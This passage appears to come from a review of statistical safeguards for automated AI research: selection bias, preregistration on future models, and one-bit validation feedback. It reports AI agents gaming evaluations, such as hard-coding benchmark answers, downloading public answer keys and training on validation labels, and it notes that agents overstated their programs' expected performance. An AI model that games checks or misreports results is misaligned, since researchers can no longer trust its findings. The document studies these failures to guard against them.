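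In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the methods are tested on the same items and tend to get the same ones right. Suppose all 20 methods get 600 of the items right and 100 wrong, and each has a two-in-three chance on each of the remaining 300. The average is still 80%, but only those 300 items can separate one method from another. They contribute √(300 × ⅔ × ⅓) / 1,000, or about 0.8 points, to the standard error, and the best score is now about 1.5 points too high. More generally, if the scores have correlation *ρ*, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A test set with too many easy items can still raise all 20 scores, but choosing the best method doesn't cause that error.

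Rerunning the winner with new seeds, as The AI Scientist does, corrects for a lucky training run, but not for test items that happen to favor the winner if every rerun uses the same ones. To correct for those, the pipeline has to score the winner once on new items. The calculation covers only a single round of selection, and adaptive reuse of the test items would add to the bias.

A bias of one to three points is enough to create a false discovery, since many machine learning papers report gains of that size. Changing the data had a much larger effect. When The AI Scientist replaced or cut down the noisy dataset, its score rose to as much as 30 points above the maximum expected from a legitimate method.

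### Why hiding the test answers is not enough

Keeping test scores away from the model that picks the winner would remove most of the selection problem but do little about the other choices. If a key holder had kept the labels for the symbol task on a separate computer, The AI Scientist could still have generated its own dataset, written the labels for it, and reported 100% without access to the hidden ones.

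Changing the split between training and test data causes a similar problem. Each new split gives slightly different scores, so a pipeline that can change the split gets another chance at a good result. Items the pipeline has already trained on may also end up in the new test set. Both systems chose their benchmarks before they had run any experiments, so there was no result to hide yet.

These changes can look like ordinary research. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper on The AI Scientist, shows the history of a real run on "shortcuts", where a network learns to recognise, say, a digit by its colour instead of its shape. The system built a set of coloured digits to test whether slowing down part of the learning would help. During the search it strengthened the misleading colour signal, added two public image datasets, rebalanced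 the training and test splits because some groups were empty, and changed how it sampled. A careful person might have made any of these changes, and fixing empty groups is good practice. But strengthening the colour signal changes what the experiment measures, so a reader of the final paper would need to know whether the system did this before or after it saw disappointing results.

Blinding would work here only if someone outside the pipeline fixed the dataset, the split and the metric as well as hiding the answers. Preregistration, which means making an unalterable record of the hypothesis and analysis plan before the results exist, would at least make later changes to them visible. Fixing everything from the start would be too strict for early exploration, when researchers often discover that a dataset is broken. A pipeline could instead explore freely and then submit a frozen program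 for the key holder to run on new data, as in *HEP-Ex-Bench*.

### Auditing the logs and code

The AI Scientist's successful workshop paper shows how hard it is to judge an experiment from the finished text alone. The paper tested whether an extra term in the training objective would help small networks handle new arithmetic expressions, and concluded that it didn't. The three reviewers scored it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10 and asked for a clearer rationale, other types of network and a wider range of tasks. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. None of the reviewers' reported criticisms mention this overlap.

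Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the complete logs and code of AI-generated research. To test the idea, they gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 research projects for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without. Where a fault was rare or absent, the researchers planted it by hand. The model judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

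| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults missed, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 13% | 42% |
| Test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 17% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 24% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 33% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 22% | 30% |

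With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as a coin toss. Access to the logs and code also raised its overall F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an auditor misses faults or raises false alarms. The improvement is large, but the auditor is still far from being able to decide whether a paper gets published.

The auditor's false alarms would matter more outside the experiment, where fewer than half of papers may have any given fault. Suppose 100 papers out of 1,000 have one. At its overall rates, the auditor would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be false. If all four checks were run and their errors were independent, about 77% of faultless papers would get at least one false flag. A person would have to review the flags, using the audit mainly to decide where to look.

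Some of these errors may be easy to fix. The published prompt for detecting selection by test score ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, which is a different fault. If the researchers used that wording in the experiment, it may have lowered the auditor's score. Stronger models should also do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when the researchers planted a leak, they edited the logs to match, so the logs contained evidence of it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs.

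Later work suggests that the organisation of the logs matters too. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) inserted errors into the records of three research systems and asked AI auditors to find them. Even auditors running on GPT-5.6 Sol missed some errors because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The auditors did best on the records of the paper's own system, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that links claims to their sources, code and experiments as the research proceeds. In their own audit, 3.6% to 16.7% of its claims still didn't match the evidence, though three other systems did worse.

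False alarms are hard to measure because an auditor is sometimes right about code that passes its tests. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 20 pieces of supposedly correct code that an AI auditor had flagged. Two gave different outputs from a reference solution, nine matched it on every input tried, and nine couldn't be settled.

A simpler check, rerunning The AI Scientist's program on the original noisy test set, would have caught the most serious problem in the Carnegie Mellon study, because the program would no longer have scored 100%. But a rerun can't show how many other experiments the system tried and left out of the paper. That requires a complete log, preferably one that a separate program writes and the agents can't edit.

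### The later AI Scientist

The *Nature* paper came out in March 2026, about six months after the four-fault study, and describes a version of The AI Scientist with newer models. The system still chooses its own datasets, starting from a list of ten examples, and a language model still picks the best experiments partly by their performance. Lu and colleagues say the system saves training and validation scores, but describe no rule that keeps test scores away from the model making the choice. They list weak methodological rigour and errors in experiments among the system's common failures. They don't cite the study by Luo and colleagues. Sakana AI did not respond to a request for comment for Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), which covered the study.

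Sakana AI says the quality of the system's papers rises as the underlying models improve, and the *Nature* paper reports a similar rise when the system runs more experiments. Both results rely on an automated reviewer that reads only the finished paper, and the Carnegie Mellon auditor could detect almost nothing from papers alone. Running more experiments also gives the system more scores to choose from, so some of the apparent improvement could come from selecting lucky results. Rerunning the winning experiments on new test items would show how much of the improvement is due to luck.

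## Fixing the analysis before the next language model is released

Preregistration protects a study best when the data do not exist yet. Researchers in a drug trial register their plan before any patient has taken the drug, so they cannot have chosen the analysis to suit the results. Preregistering a very large training run offers similar protection, because few teams could afford to repeat the run until the result matched their forecast. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) describes a team that registered a forecast of a model's final loss, a measure of its prediction errors, for a run of 10²³ calculations.

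With a released language model, however, a researcher can ask a question for a few cents, read the answers, reword the question and try again. After fifty attempts, the researcher can register the wording that worked, run the experiment once more and report that the result matched the plan. The registration would predate the reported run, but the result would still carry the selection bias of the earlier search. Statisticians call this kind of searching p-hacking, after the p-value that researchers try to push below a threshold, and a research pipeline does it routinely.

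### Writing down every choice

Preregistration was already common in medicine and psychology when *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed questions for NLP researchers to answer in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) extends the idea to studies that use AI agents as participants, such as in economic games or moral dilemmas. It lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust after seeing results. These include the model and its version, the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and the statistical test. Many of these adjustments would not be visible to readers. For example, a researcher could test GPT-4, Claude and Gemini but publish a paper that mentions only GPT-4.

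To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested for anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen (the anchor). She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a check on the finding.

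Vaccaro's template asks researchers to register:

- the exact version of each model, its settings and its limits on length and retries;
- every prompt, word for word;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it;
- the rules for excluding refused or garbled answers, and the prompt and version of any model that grades the answers;
- the pilot history, including how many prompts and which models the researcher tried beforehand.

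Researchers who test several models or prompts have to list them all in the plan and report them all in the paper. They can still adapt a study to its pilot data if they first write a rule for doing so, such as switching to harder questions when accuracy exceeds 90%. They can also run analyses that aren't in the plan if they label the results as exploratory.

The economist John Horton and colleagues argued that preregistration offers little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because cost no longer limits how many versions researchers can try. She is right that they need it more, but the template alone isn't enough. It asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data and to disclose their pilots, and outsiders can't check either statement. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie. She also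 points out that sharing the code doesn't solve this, because the final program reproduces only the version that worked.

### Registering for the next model

A proposal from June 2026 removes the opportunity to search instead of asking researchers to describe it. They must run the decisive test on a model that nobody has released when they register the plan. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers develop the experiment on current models, with as much trial and error as they like.
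2. They register the finished prompts, settings and analysis, together with a rule for which future models count.
3. They wait. The first eligible model released after registration becomes the test model.
4. They run the registered procedure on that model and report the result, whether or not it is the one they wanted.

The team that made the proposal followed it in its own study. Its rule allowed general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. It excluded small versions and specialised ones, such as coding models. If several eligible models came out together, the team would use the one OpenRouter listed first. The team also registered a plan for unusable answers. It would rerun each one once, drop it if it failed again, and exclude a model if more than half its answers were unusable.

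Researchers had used future models as unseen data before the June proposal. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted formulas that predict a model's performance on complex tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks. They registered the formulas and promised to report their accuracy on later models. The proposal applies the same idea to almost any experiment that runs on a language model. The developer of the next model acts as the key holder in a blind analysis, usually without knowing it. Once that model is out, anyone can search it for a convenient result, but the following release provides a new test.

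The team argues that it is not enough to delay the study and use the newest model, although that would be simpler. A researcher who hasn't committed to an analysis can still try different versions of the experiment on the new model and choose among them. On four of the six eligible models released after the team's own registration, at least one version of the experiment gave a false result.

### How often favourable results survived

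To measure the protection, the team chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate the public release of chatbots, so the team took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the other, a model saw 100 pairs of daily food logs and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Intake was lower on the second day in exactly half the pairs.

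The team ran both tasks on 20 models with 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the randomness of the answers and whether the model received the items one at a time or in batches of ten. Some prompts were biased towards an answer, for example by describing polished wording as a possible sign of AI writing. A configuration counted as a successful p-hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to put at least 53% of the lower-calorie days second. The team then checked whether the same configuration succeeded on the next model released. The last row of the table is calculated from the team's published results.

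| | Peer reviews | Food logs |
|---|---|---|
| False results on the earlier model | 23 | 44 |
| Survived on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Share of all results that crossed the threshold | about 12% | about 24% |

Roughly three-quarters of the false results therefore disappeared. In the preregistered part of the study, seven configurations had worked on GPT-5.4, the latest model before registration, but only one of them worked on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model afterwards. Preregistration stopped fewer false results when a researcher deliberately registered the configuration with the highest score or the best record on past models, but it still stopped at least 60% of them. When each company's models were analyzed separately, the figure was at least 50%, though some of these groups were very small.

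The food-log results are weaker evidence about p-hacking than the headline figure suggests. A model that answered by tossing a coin would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. After the change of model, configurations that had given favourable results did so again at nearly the same rate as configurations overall, so most of those results were probably noise, and new food logs might have removed them just as well. Only two of about 184 usable results reached 59%, a score that coin tossing would reach less than 5% of the time. The team found the protection fairly stable at other thresholds, except very low ones, but stricter thresholds leave few false results to count.

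The peer reviews provide better evidence of a bias that carries over from one model to the next, which changing the model can't remove. When given the reviews in batches of ten, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 each called 3% of them AI-written, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 13% AI-written.

The team also planted real effects to check that the safeguard didn't make them disappear. It resampled the food logs so that the second day was truly lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. Tests on the next model detected these effects about as often as repeat tests on the same model. The team used the same loose threshold and ran this check only on the food logs.

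### When an effect disappears

If an effect fails to appear on the next model, the researcher may have found it only by searching through many analyses, or the new model may really behave differently. The peer reviews suggest that models do differ in this way. None of the five models released after Grok 4.20 reached the 3% threshold in any usable configuration, perhaps because newer models are better at the task. A configuration that missed the threshold on one of these models could still have shown a repeatable bias in that model's predecessor.

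The planted effects don't show which explanation is right, because they were properties of the food logs, which stayed the same when the model changed. In a study of anchoring, the effect is a property of the model. One way to separate the two explanations is to also run the registered procedure on the old model with new questions. If the effect appears on the old model but not the new one, the models probably differ. If it appears on neither, the earlier search is the likelier explanation. The developer may have altered or withdrawn the old model by then, so this works best with open-weight models, whose files researchers can keep.

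A prompt developed for one model may also confuse the next, and rewriting it after the release would reopen the search. In the food-log task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave too few usable answers to be counted.

### The wait

Someone who registered a plan on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model, with a median of about 10 days. The longest gap, over the winter, was 49 days. The wait is longer if the plan is restricted to one company. Google's releases on the team's list, for example, include a gap of 89 days.

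Two weeks is a short delay for most human researchers, who may take longer to write the paper, but a long one for a pipeline that can run an experiment in minutes and then build on the result. The pipeline could keep exploring with current models and reserve the next release for claims intended for publication. The June team recommends building the procedure into automated research systems so that they commit to a plan whenever they analyse data with a language model.

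### Registering many plans and reporting one

A pipeline might also write hundreds of plans while it waits for the next model. If each false result had a 27% chance of surviving, and the chances were independent, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of ten survived. The pipeline could then publish a surviving result with a genuine registration from before the model's release.

The team replies that every form of preregistration has this weakness and that registries already limit it. AsPredicted, a registration website, flags and blocks near-duplicates. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, plans for similar studies registered within days of each other also link to one another. These measures suit people who register a few studies a year, but a pipeline could easily get around them by varying the wording or spreading its plans over several registries. The team also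 suggests a public registry for all studies of this kind.

Two recent papers show how little a registration may reveal. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) registered its work in timestamped files in the project's own repository, each with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper discloses that no outside registry holds them. A hash can show that a file has not changed since the hash became public, but not how many other files the researchers wrote. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), one of the four preregistered studies had an outside registration due to stay hidden until July 2027. The researchers released it early with the paper, along with the frozen plans for all four studies and a record of where the fourth departed from its plan.

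Readers need to see how many plans a pipeline produced as well as what the plans contained. The pipeline's operator could freeze each plan before scoring, as Anthropic did in an August 2026 study, and have a separate program number the plans and publish all the results. Readers could then see whether the successful plan was one of ten or one of five hundred, and correct for that number.

### Who can use a model before its release

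Fixing the analysis before a model's release also offers no protection if the researcher already has access to the model. The developer has access, often for months before release, and so do outside testers. A company's own pipeline could try many analyses on an unreleased model, register the one with the best result, and "confirm" it on release day. The pipeline could instead register analyses to run on a competitor's next model, although partners and testers may have early access to that too.

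Even a model's release date can be unclear. The June study and OpenRouter's *Grok 4.20* both date that model to March 31, 2026. But SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, from the developer formerly called xAI, list it as live on March 10, and OpenRouter's *xAI* (2026) dates a beta version to March 12. The team registered its plan in March, so some version of its "future" model may already have been public. The beta and the later model may have differed, and nothing suggests that the team tested either in advance. A team could avoid this doubt by excluding any model that had a public preview before it registered its plan.

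### Claims about language models in general

The proposal suits claims that should hold for the next capable model as well as current ones, such as "language models show anchoring" or "this way of prompting improves arithmetic". It also suits studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to sort thousands of documents, where any competent model should give roughly the same answer. A plan that names several models in advance gives stronger evidence than one that stops at the first, because a single new model is only one test of a general claim. The June team later ran its plan on five subsequent releases.

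Fixing the analysis before the next model is released does not suit a claim about one model. A hospital that wants to know whether Claude Opus 4.8 gives safe advice about drug doses learns little from testing its successor. It needs to test the same model on new questions. A key holder would write these and keep them from the researchers until the analysis plan was fixed, much as *HEP-Ex-Bench* keeps its datasets sealed. The method also does not suit a pipeline that trains its own models. Another company's next release provides a new test only if the pipeline can apply its training method to that model, which requires the model's files and money for another training run.

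## Research agents that reuse one validation set

The Muon g-2 collaboration revealed its final result once, whereas a research pipeline can compute hundreds of scores on the same validation set in a few days. The 2.4-point selection bias was calculated earlier on the assumption that these scores did not influence which methods the pipeline tried. When they do, which is called adaptive reuse, the error can be much larger.

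### How scores give away hidden answers

In an invented example, a validation set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and coin tosses decided the answers, so no method can have a true accuracy above 50%. An agent can't see the answers, but it can submit a list of guesses and get back the percentage it got right.

The agent submits 500 lists of random guesses, most of which score between 48% and 52%. It reverses every guess in the lists that scored below 50%, which turns a 49% list into a 51% list, and then takes a majority vote of all 500 lists on each question. The combined list would score about 71%, because the 500 scores together reveal a good deal about the answers even though no single score reveals any one of them. The same procedure would be no better than guessing on new questions.

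A real pipeline builds on the changes that raise its score rather than voting on random guesses, but some of those changes will have helped only on the items in this validation set. Rounding the scores wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the agent in the example only needed to know whether each list scored above half.

### The theory from 2015

Two papers from 2015 started the theory of how to reuse hidden data safely. In *The reusable holdout*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that a held-out set can answer many questions, even when each question depends on earlier answers, if the answers reveal little enough about the data. One way to limit what they reveal is to add random noise. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's *The Ladder* dealt with machine learning competitions, where entrants see their score on a leaderboard and submit again. Their leaderboard releases a new, rounded score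 only when an entry clearly beats the previous best.

Reuse has done less harm in practice than the theory allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old images mostly carried over to the new ones.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, test the possible explanation that successful methods are short to describe. A one-line description, such as one that names a familiar type of network and a few settings, can hold little information about particular validation items.

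The mathematics behind this is a counting argument. For one model chosen without looking at the validation data, the chance that its score on *n* items differs from its true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²). If the agent could end up with any of *M* models, the chance that at least one of them is that far off is at most *M* times larger. Setting this chance equal to an acceptable error probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the margin:

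*ε* = √( ln(2*M*/*δ*) / 2*n* )

With 5,000 items and an error probability of 5%, a single model fixed in advance has a margin of error of 1.9 points. An experiment that reveals its result once is like a test of one such model.

If an agent sees 50 exact scores, the margin grows to about 21 points. Each score can take 5,001 values, and each of the 5,001⁵⁰ possible sequences of scores could lead the agent to a different model. If the agent receives only a yes or a no each time, there are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences and the margin is about 6 points.

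### One bit at a time

Bertran and colleagues reduce the margin further by limiting the number of times the answer can be yes. Their version of the Ladder works like this:

1. Before the search starts, the researchers fix the maximum number of queries, *T*, and the maximum number of improvements, *K*.
2. The agent trains a model and submits it.
3. A separate program scores the model on the validation set and keeps the score to itself.
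4. If the score beats the best so far, the program stores the model as the new best and returns a 1. Otherwise it returns a 0.
5. The agent uses the reply to choose its next model, and the search stops when it reaches either limit.

The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The model at the *j*th improvement therefore depends on the validation data only through the positions of the other *j* − 1 improvements among the remaining *T* − 1 queries. The number of ways to place them is the binomial coefficient *N*ⱼ = C(*T* − 1, *j* − 1), which takes the place of *M*:

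*ε*ⱼ = √( ln(2*N*ⱼ/*δ*ⱼ) / 2*n* )

Here *δ*ⱼ is the share of the total error probability assigned to the *j*th improvement.

Bertran and colleagues work through an example with 50 queries, at most seven improvements, 5,000 validation items and a total error probability of 5%. Dividing the 5% equally gives each improvement a share of 0.05/7, or about 0.0071. At the first improvement, *N*₁ = 1, so the margin is √(ln 280 / 10,000), or about 2.4 points. At the seventh, the other six improvements could fall in C(49, 6) = 13,983,816 ways, and the margin is about 4.7 points. The margin only about doubles because it depends on the logarithm of the number of possible histories.

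The limit on improvements matters as much as the single-bit reply. In the coin-toss example, an agent could change one guess at a time and learn for certain from each reply whether the new guess was right. After a thousand replies, it would know every answer. With a limit of seven improvements, the search would end after the agent corrected six guesses.

The researchers must also choose both limits before the search. If they look at the sequence of replies and then pick limits that give a small margin, the guarantee no longer holds, for the same reason that registering an analysis after seeing the results doesn't work.

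### Eight datasets and very short prompts

Bertran and colleagues tested how real agents behave by running Claude Opus on eight datasets. The tasks were predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene data, classifying film reviews by sentiment, classifying images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, generating images, modelling text from Wikipedia, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. An "explorer" agent changed a training program, trained a model, received its validation score and tried again, sometimes several hundred times. The validation items stayed outside its workspace. The researchers used a held-out set of the same size as the validation set to measure how much the validation scores overstated performance.

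The exaggeration was small. Validation and held-out results stayed close together throughout the search on all eight datasets.

The next experiment tested whether the explorers' methods could be described briefly. Each time an explorer reached a new best score, a second agent read its logs and summarized the method in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or fragments of words). A "reproducer" agent with no memory of the search received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. One prompt for CIFAR-10 listed the layers of the network, the learning rate, the batch size and little else. With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 models. The three failures were on the two image recognition tasks.

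The reproducers were using the prompts. With a blank prompt, they did about as well as the explorer's first attempt and never came close to its later ones. In a separate test on language modelling, prompts as short as 16 tokens worked, but 8-token prompts, which left out the batch size and two details of the network's design, failed.

The 5% threshold is lenient. If the explorer reaches 94% accuracy, a reproducer passes with anything above 89.3%, so the explorer could gain several points by overfitting without failing the test. The formal guarantee for short prompts is also weak. A 32-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows so many combinations that the guarantee's margin with 5,000 items is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is loose and that it covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The direct comparison with the held-out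 set is better evidence against overfitting.

Then they replaced the numerical scores with the one-bit reply. On the held-out sets of all eight datasets, with three runs per dataset, agents that received only the bit did as well as agents that received full scores, or slightly better. One bit gives an agent enough information about the order of the candidates to guide its search, without the other information in the scores.

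For the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues also calculated the margins with a tighter formula that accounts for the accuracy reached. For CIFAR-10, where accuracy was about 94%, the margin shrank from 4.7 points to 2.5 on the wider side. The actual gaps between validation and held-out accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within their margins. Some later models were far enough ahead of earlier ones that their margins didn't overlap, so the improvement didn't come from a lucky choice.

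Claude may have seen some of these public datasets in training, which the counting argument doesn't account for. The results also come from one family of models, and the margins apply only to searches of at most 50 queries. The results are good evidence that ordinary searches of this size cause little overfitting on validation sets with thousands of items, but they don't cover a pipeline that runs for months.

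### Agents that could read the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the agents that their sole objective was to maximise the validation score and let them open the validation items and labels. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels.

The agents trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Reproducers working from 128-token prompts failed to match any of those 38 results, because a short prompt couldn't contain the memorised items. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. Asking a fresh agent to repeat a result from a short description could therefore detect gross overfitting, though overfitting by a few points would count as honest under the 10% threshold.

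The agents in the stress test overfitted by training on the validation answers, which restricting access to the data would prevent. This is a different problem from reusing scores, so the test does not show that reuse is dangerous. The prompt and the agents' access also changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. A fairer test of reuse would keep the validation items hidden, tell the agent to maximise its score by any means, and let it request thousands of scores.

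### When there are only a few dozen items

By the counting argument, small datasets should cause more trouble, and an example from economics is consistent with this. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, asked a coding agent to find a better way to combine professional forecasts of euro-area growth. The agent tried about 200 versions in each of three separate runs, and each version was scored on 65 quarterly forecasts from 1999 to 2016. Shin kept the quarters from 2017 to 2025 outside the agent's workspace until the search was over.

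| Run | Error during the search (simple average of forecasts = 1) | Error on later quarters (simple average of forecasts = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three methods looked better than a simple average during the search. On the later quarters, the first two lost part of their advantage and the third did worse than the average. The pandemic doesn't explain the third method's failure, because it did even worse without the 2020 quarters, at 1.165. But the economy may have changed in other ways, and 36 quarters are too few to measure differences precisely. The agent may also have known something about recent growth from its training, which would make the later quarters an easier test than they appear.

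Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, used a slightly larger dataset of 258 recordings. They asked agents to identify which Quran verses appeared in an error-filled speech transcript and to divide the transcript by verse. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each did three runs of up to 30 experiments or an hour. The score added up the errors, so a perfect program would get about 0 and an empty one got 2.

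The first study had no held-out set, and its scoring report gave the correct verse number for every mistake a program made. Codex averaged 0.007 against Claude's 0.078, and it got much of that lead by writing answers into its programs. The three final Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers each, and the Claude programs contained none. One Codex program had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript and returned its verse.

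In the second study, the researchers held out 107 recordings and left 151 for the search. They also told the agents that a held-out set existed, removed the correct answers from the scoring report and gave each run its own isolated copy of the files. This time none of the programs contained memorised verse numbers.

The paper's conclusion credits the announcement of the held-out set, but its analysis is more careful. Four things changed at once, and two of them made memorising useless whatever the agents believed. The report stopped printing answers that an agent could copy, and answers to the search recordings didn't help on other recordings. A test that changed only the announcement would show whether telling an agent about hidden data affects its behaviour.

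Overfitting continued in a milder form. The two best Codex runs had errors of about 0.008 on the search recordings and about 0.08, ten times as high, on the held-out ones. But Codex's programs still identified and divided the held-out verses better than Claude's (an error of 0.085 against 0.121), contrary to what the researchers expected. Codex lost its lead on the full score because one of its programs mistook a recording of something else for a recitation. A reused score can therefore be a poor measure of error even when the search has found a better method.

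The isolated copies were necessary because runs could otherwise share information. During an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run read a Claude run's unfinished solution through a shared version history, and Claude twice saved notes for future runs in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs. In the one-bit method, sharing like this would carry information between searches that the guarantee would not account for.

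### Overfitting or noisy scores?

Earlier studies found that agents' test results in machine learning competitions began to fall if the agents searched for too long, and attributed this to overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cause was noisy evaluation. The paper tests Meta's agent system, also called AIRA2, on 30 past competitions from the website Kaggle.

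In the earlier systems, each agent could split the data in its own way and report its own score, so one candidate might be tested on easier validation items than another. A bug in an agent's scoring code could also give a poor model a perfect score, which then kept it ranked first for the rest of the search.

AIRA2 divides the labelled data once, before the search. Agents train on 80% of it. A separate program scores every candidate on the same hidden 10% and returns only the score, which guides the search. The last 10% is used only to choose the winner after the search. The competition's test data are separate from all three sets.

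When Hambardzumyan and colleagues went back to self-reported scores, the old problem returned. The system's average rank was better than 56.8% of human competitors after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. With the hidden evaluation, it was better than 71.8% and then 76.0%. The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains from hidden evaluation than these figures imply (13.0 and 18.4 percentage points instead of 15.0 and 19.7), but the gain is still larger after 72 hours than after 24.

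That comparison can't separate noise from overfitting, because hidden evaluation changes several things at once. A second comparison separates them better. If the agents were fitting their methods to the reused 10%, choosing the winner by its score on that data should give worse test results than choosing it by its score on the unused 10%. The two choices gave nearly the same test results, which kept improving under both. AIRA2 attributes the earlier decline to noisy evaluation, and this experiment supports that explanation for searches of up to three days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting may appear when agents get more computing power.

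The noise was no longer random in the final result, because selection favoured candidates with lucky splits and faulty scoring code. Using the same split for every candidate removes one source of that luck, but it doesn't stop an agent from finding answers elsewhere. On a separate set of tasks, one AIRA2 agent downloaded a benchmark's public answers and got a perfect score.

### Replacing a worn-out validation panel

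Reusing a validation set may hold back the research even when it does not inflate the score much. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this with agents that write programs to play games. The main game was an unpublished dungeon game, and each finished program played 80 games that its agent had never seen.

Left alone, the agents checked their final programs poorly. In 65 of the 91 sessions that the agent chose to end, the last round of checks used no new games. The game is deterministic, so rerunning an unchanged program on the same games gives the same results and adds no evidence. Of the agents' 21 claims about how well their final programs would do, 18 were too high.

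Huang and Xiao then paused sessions partway through and continued each one as two copies. One copy kept its panel of validation games, and the other got a fresh panel of the same kind. Nothing else differed, and the agents weren't told which panel they had.

With Claude Fable 5, the copy with the fresh panel won all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 percentage points on the hidden games (95% interval 4.6 to 20.1). This is probably because an agent has few failures to learn from once its program handles the old games, while new games expose more faults.

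The nine-out-of-nine result is less secure than it looks, because the team started 12 pairs and three were never completed. If those three had all gone the other way, chance alone would produce a result at least as good as nine out of 12 about 7% of the time. All 12 pairs with Claude Opus 5 finished and showed no clear difference, but most of its programs were already winning all 80 games when the sessions were paused. Eight pairs with Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference either, and some of those agents never used the validation panel. Fresh data seem to help when a program has room to improve and its agent runs the checks.

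### Testing each improvement

The one-bit method gives a margin for each model's score. A pipeline that builds each new version on the last may need the more specific assurance that each step was a real improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure called REUSE that provides this.

In each round, an agent proposes *K* changes to the current system. REUSE compares each changed system with the current one on a fixed evaluation set and counts only the items that exactly one of them gets right. If the change made no difference, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either system. REUSE accepts a change only if the new system wins more of them than chance would plausibly explain, and it reports to the agent only which change, if any, it accepted.

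The level of proof has to cover every history the agent could have seen. In round *t*, after *p* accepted changes, REUSE allows each comparison this much of the total error probability *α*:

*δ* = *α* / [ *t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1) ]

The binomial coefficient counts the ways the earlier acceptances could have been distributed among the rounds. The power of *K* accounts for the changes that could have won each time and the *K* changes now under test. The other two factors keep the sum over all rounds and histories below *α*.

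With *α* at 5% and eight changes per round, the allowance is about 0.0016 in the first round. By round 100, after three accepted changes, it is about 4 in 10¹⁶. As the allowance shrinks, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect grows. With two systems that differ on 10% of items, it rises from about 2.7 points to about 6 with 2,000 items, and from about 1.2 points to 2.7 with 10,000.

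Sun and colleagues tested this on a dataset about forest cover. A small language model proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds, and 50,000 separate items showed whether each accepted change was a real improvement. These are the results with 2,000 evaluation items, over 30 runs for each rule:

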